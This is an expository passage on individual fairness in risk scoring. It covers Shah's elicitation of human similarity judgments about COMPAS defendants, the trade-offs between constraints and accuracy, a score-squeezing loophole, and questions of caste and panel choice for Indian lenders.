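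These results support asking people for their judgments before choosing a constraint. Each candidate standard that their answers rule out reduces the change needed to satisfy the rest, or at worst has no effect on it. The designer can stop asking once an acceptable change would satisfy all the remaining candidates, even if some pairs are still in doubt.

Some answers are worth much more than others. In Shah's alternating example, the number of similarity judgments needed to find out which standard applies does not grow with the number of people. About 380 answers would be enough for 95% confidence, using the response curve that Shah assumed when fitting real judgments. Giving comparable people equal scores then costs at most twice the minimum, as long as the allowed gap is no more than half the existing one. Getting very close to the minimum means measuring the tolerance precisely, and the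 number of answers for that grows with the square of the number of people. A lender with a limited budget should therefore find out first which borrowers people regard as comparable. (The calculation assumes independent answers from a stable population, which is optimistic given how much the wording of a question can change people's judgments.)

The factor $n-1$ is a worst case from a deliberately awkward arrangement of people, and Shah's experiments do not measure the factor for the standards of two real communities. A lender could also guess one candidate standard and correct it later, which is less demanding than satisfying them all. The scores might not have to move far, but borrowers would live under the wrong standard until the lender corrected it.

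### What respondents said about defendants

Shah also gave ten annotators 500 pairs of Black COMPAS defendants and 500 pairs of white COMPAS defendants, and asked whether a risk system should treat the two people in each pair similarly. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for Black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shah then used the majority's answers to fit a separate distance formula for each group.

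Next, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 pairs that the formula counted as similar, with both risk scores, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. Black respondents accepted 42% of the differences and white respondents 50%. A respondent's tolerance was the gap he or she would accept half the time. The median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents.

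This is weak evidence that the two communities have different standards. On a stricter measure requiring 90% acceptance, the medians were 0.035 and 0.060, and the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.075. The middle half of white respondents ranged from 0.035 to 0.178, a far wider spread than the gap between the panels. Each panel also judged only defendants of its own race, so even a clear difference could have come from the defendants' records rather than the respondents' ideas of fairness.

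Shah then trained models to predict reoffending, penalising them when similar people's scores were too far apart. The results below are averages over five runs, all checked against limits of 0.039 for Black defendants and 0.063 for white defendants:

| Model | Similar pairs over the limit | Accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a limit of 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
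| Trained with limits of 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| First model, with scores squeezed towards 0.5 | 0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

The tighter limits removed most of the violations while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, these figures do not show how much enforcing the respondents' own standard would reduce accuracy, because Shah trained the models on partly different facts from those used to fit the distance formula. Shah left out charge severity and sex and added two of COMPAS's own risk scores.

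The last row shows a loophole. Squeezing shrinks every score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of what it was, so 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.2 becomes 0.47. All the gaps become acceptable, but everyone stays on the same side of 0.5, so a court that detained people who scored above 0.5 would detain the same people as before. The squeezing can be detected by comparing the squared error with 0.25, which is what a system that scored everybody at 0.5 would get. Shah concludes that developers should report predictive error alongside compliance. A lender should also apply the constraint to people's chances of getting a loan, as in Dwork and colleagues' original definition, because borrowers care more about the loan than the score.

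### Choices that come before the first question

All these judgments about pairs of people concern American criminal-risk records. None of the constraints came from the judgments of Indian borrowers or of defendants whom a risk system had scored. The methods would run on Indian loan records, but these studies give no grounds for using the tolerances of 0.039 and 0.063 there.

Someone also has to decide which pairs to ask about. Shah's standards cover only pairs within a community, so gaps between communities go unchecked. The students in Jung and colleagues' study could compare defendants of different races, and an Indian panel could likewise compare Dalit and Brahmin applicants. If Dalit and Brahmin panellists disagreed, the lender would have to choose whose answers to follow, and Shah treats that as a moral choice that collecting more judgments cannot settle. Choosing the panel is a value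 judgment for the same reason.

The choice of facts on the card also matters. Jung and colleagues showed each defendant's race, which let students discount a record that they attributed to heavy policing. Shah left race off the cards and paired only defendants of the same race, so respondents could not make that allowance. An Indian lender would have to decide whether to show caste. Leaving it out would make it harder for prejudiced panellists to give Dalits lower scores, but it would also prevent anyone from saying that a Dalit applicant who earned the same income after worse schooling deserves the better score.
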